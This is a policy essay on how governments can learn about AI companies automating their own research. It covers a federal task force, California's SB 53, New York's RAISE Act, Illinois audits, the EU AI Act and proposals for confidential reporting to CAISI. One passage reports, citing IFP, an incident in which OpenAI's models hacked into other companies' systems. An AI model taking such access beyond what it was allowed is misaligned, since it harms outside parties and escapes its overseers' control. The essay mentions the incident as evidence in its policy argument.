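In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News reports that it has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report should be due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also review existing ways of reporting AI incidents. That makes it the most immediate opportunity to decide what companies should report, though Clayton has emphasised the risk of losing the lead to other countries.

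### What California's law reveals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires frontier companies to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including risks from models they use internally, and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

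SB 53 provides more information about how companies say they manage risks than about how fast AI is improving. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. A company can describe a careful procedure for internal models without saying how much research those models do. IFP also says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its models hacked into other companies' systems.

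How much California learns will also depend on choices it makes now. Ziosi and her co-authors say the open questions include which companies are covered, how detailed the frameworks are and how incident reports are sorted. They say California will need to get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates its own development. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits of frontier models. An audit can show whether a company follows its framework, but it won't measure automation unless the framework includes such measurements.

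A federal law that replaces the state laws could interrupt the collection of this evidence just as it begins. Congress could prevent that by keeping the states' definitions, or by keeping the states' reporting requirements in force until the federal ones take effect.

The European Union relies less on what companies choose to reveal. Unlike CAISI, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and other information under the AI Act. It can also evaluate the model if that information is insufficient. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

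### Should companies have to report?

Supporters of mandatory reporting want the government to learn of changes inside companies before the public sees their effects. Voluntary reporting can't guarantee this, because each company chooses what to measure and when to stop publishing. The government has compelled reporting before. According to IFP, it used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to gather information privately about frontier AI development, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finalised the rule.

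The burden on companies seems manageable if the list is short. Anthropic already calculates the share of research that AI leads and the share of research compute that goes to safety, so reporting them would take little extra work. A list as long as IFP's would take much more, because measuring how much each technique contributes to progress is a research project. A long list would burden smaller developers most, which is a good reason to require reporting only from the few companies with the most capable models.

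Leaks are a more serious objection, because a government office that held the research secrets of all the leading companies would attract spies. But the figures that matter most for monitoring are totals and percentages, which would help a rival much less than a description of how a company trains its models. Assessors could inspect the underlying records at the company and take away only the results.

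Critics are right that a government could become dependent on companies' own figures. A law that requires companies to report a number without a way to check it might make this worse, because people would trust the number more than they should once it appeared in an official report. A reporting duty should therefore come with a right to inspect a random sample of the records behind each figure. CAISI would need more than its current $10 million to do this regularly without giving up much of its testing, but it could start with less than the full $84 million.

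At first, it would be sensible for crossing a threshold to trigger only an inspection. If it automatically cut a company's computing power, the company would have a strong reason to keep its reported figures just below the threshold. An inspection would leave less to gain from cheating, and the government could find out whether the threshold worked before attaching heavier consequences to it. This would somewhat slow the response in a real emergency, but while estimates of acceleration vary so much, an automatic response would too often depend on which analysis the government chose.

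Congress could start by adding two figures to the confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act: the share of research tasks that AI leads, under a common definition, and the division of computing power between training, experiments and internal use. It could let CAISI replace either figure after explaining the change publicly and having companies report the old and new figures together for a period. This would keep the data comparable over time without writing a fixed list into law, which some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop worried about.
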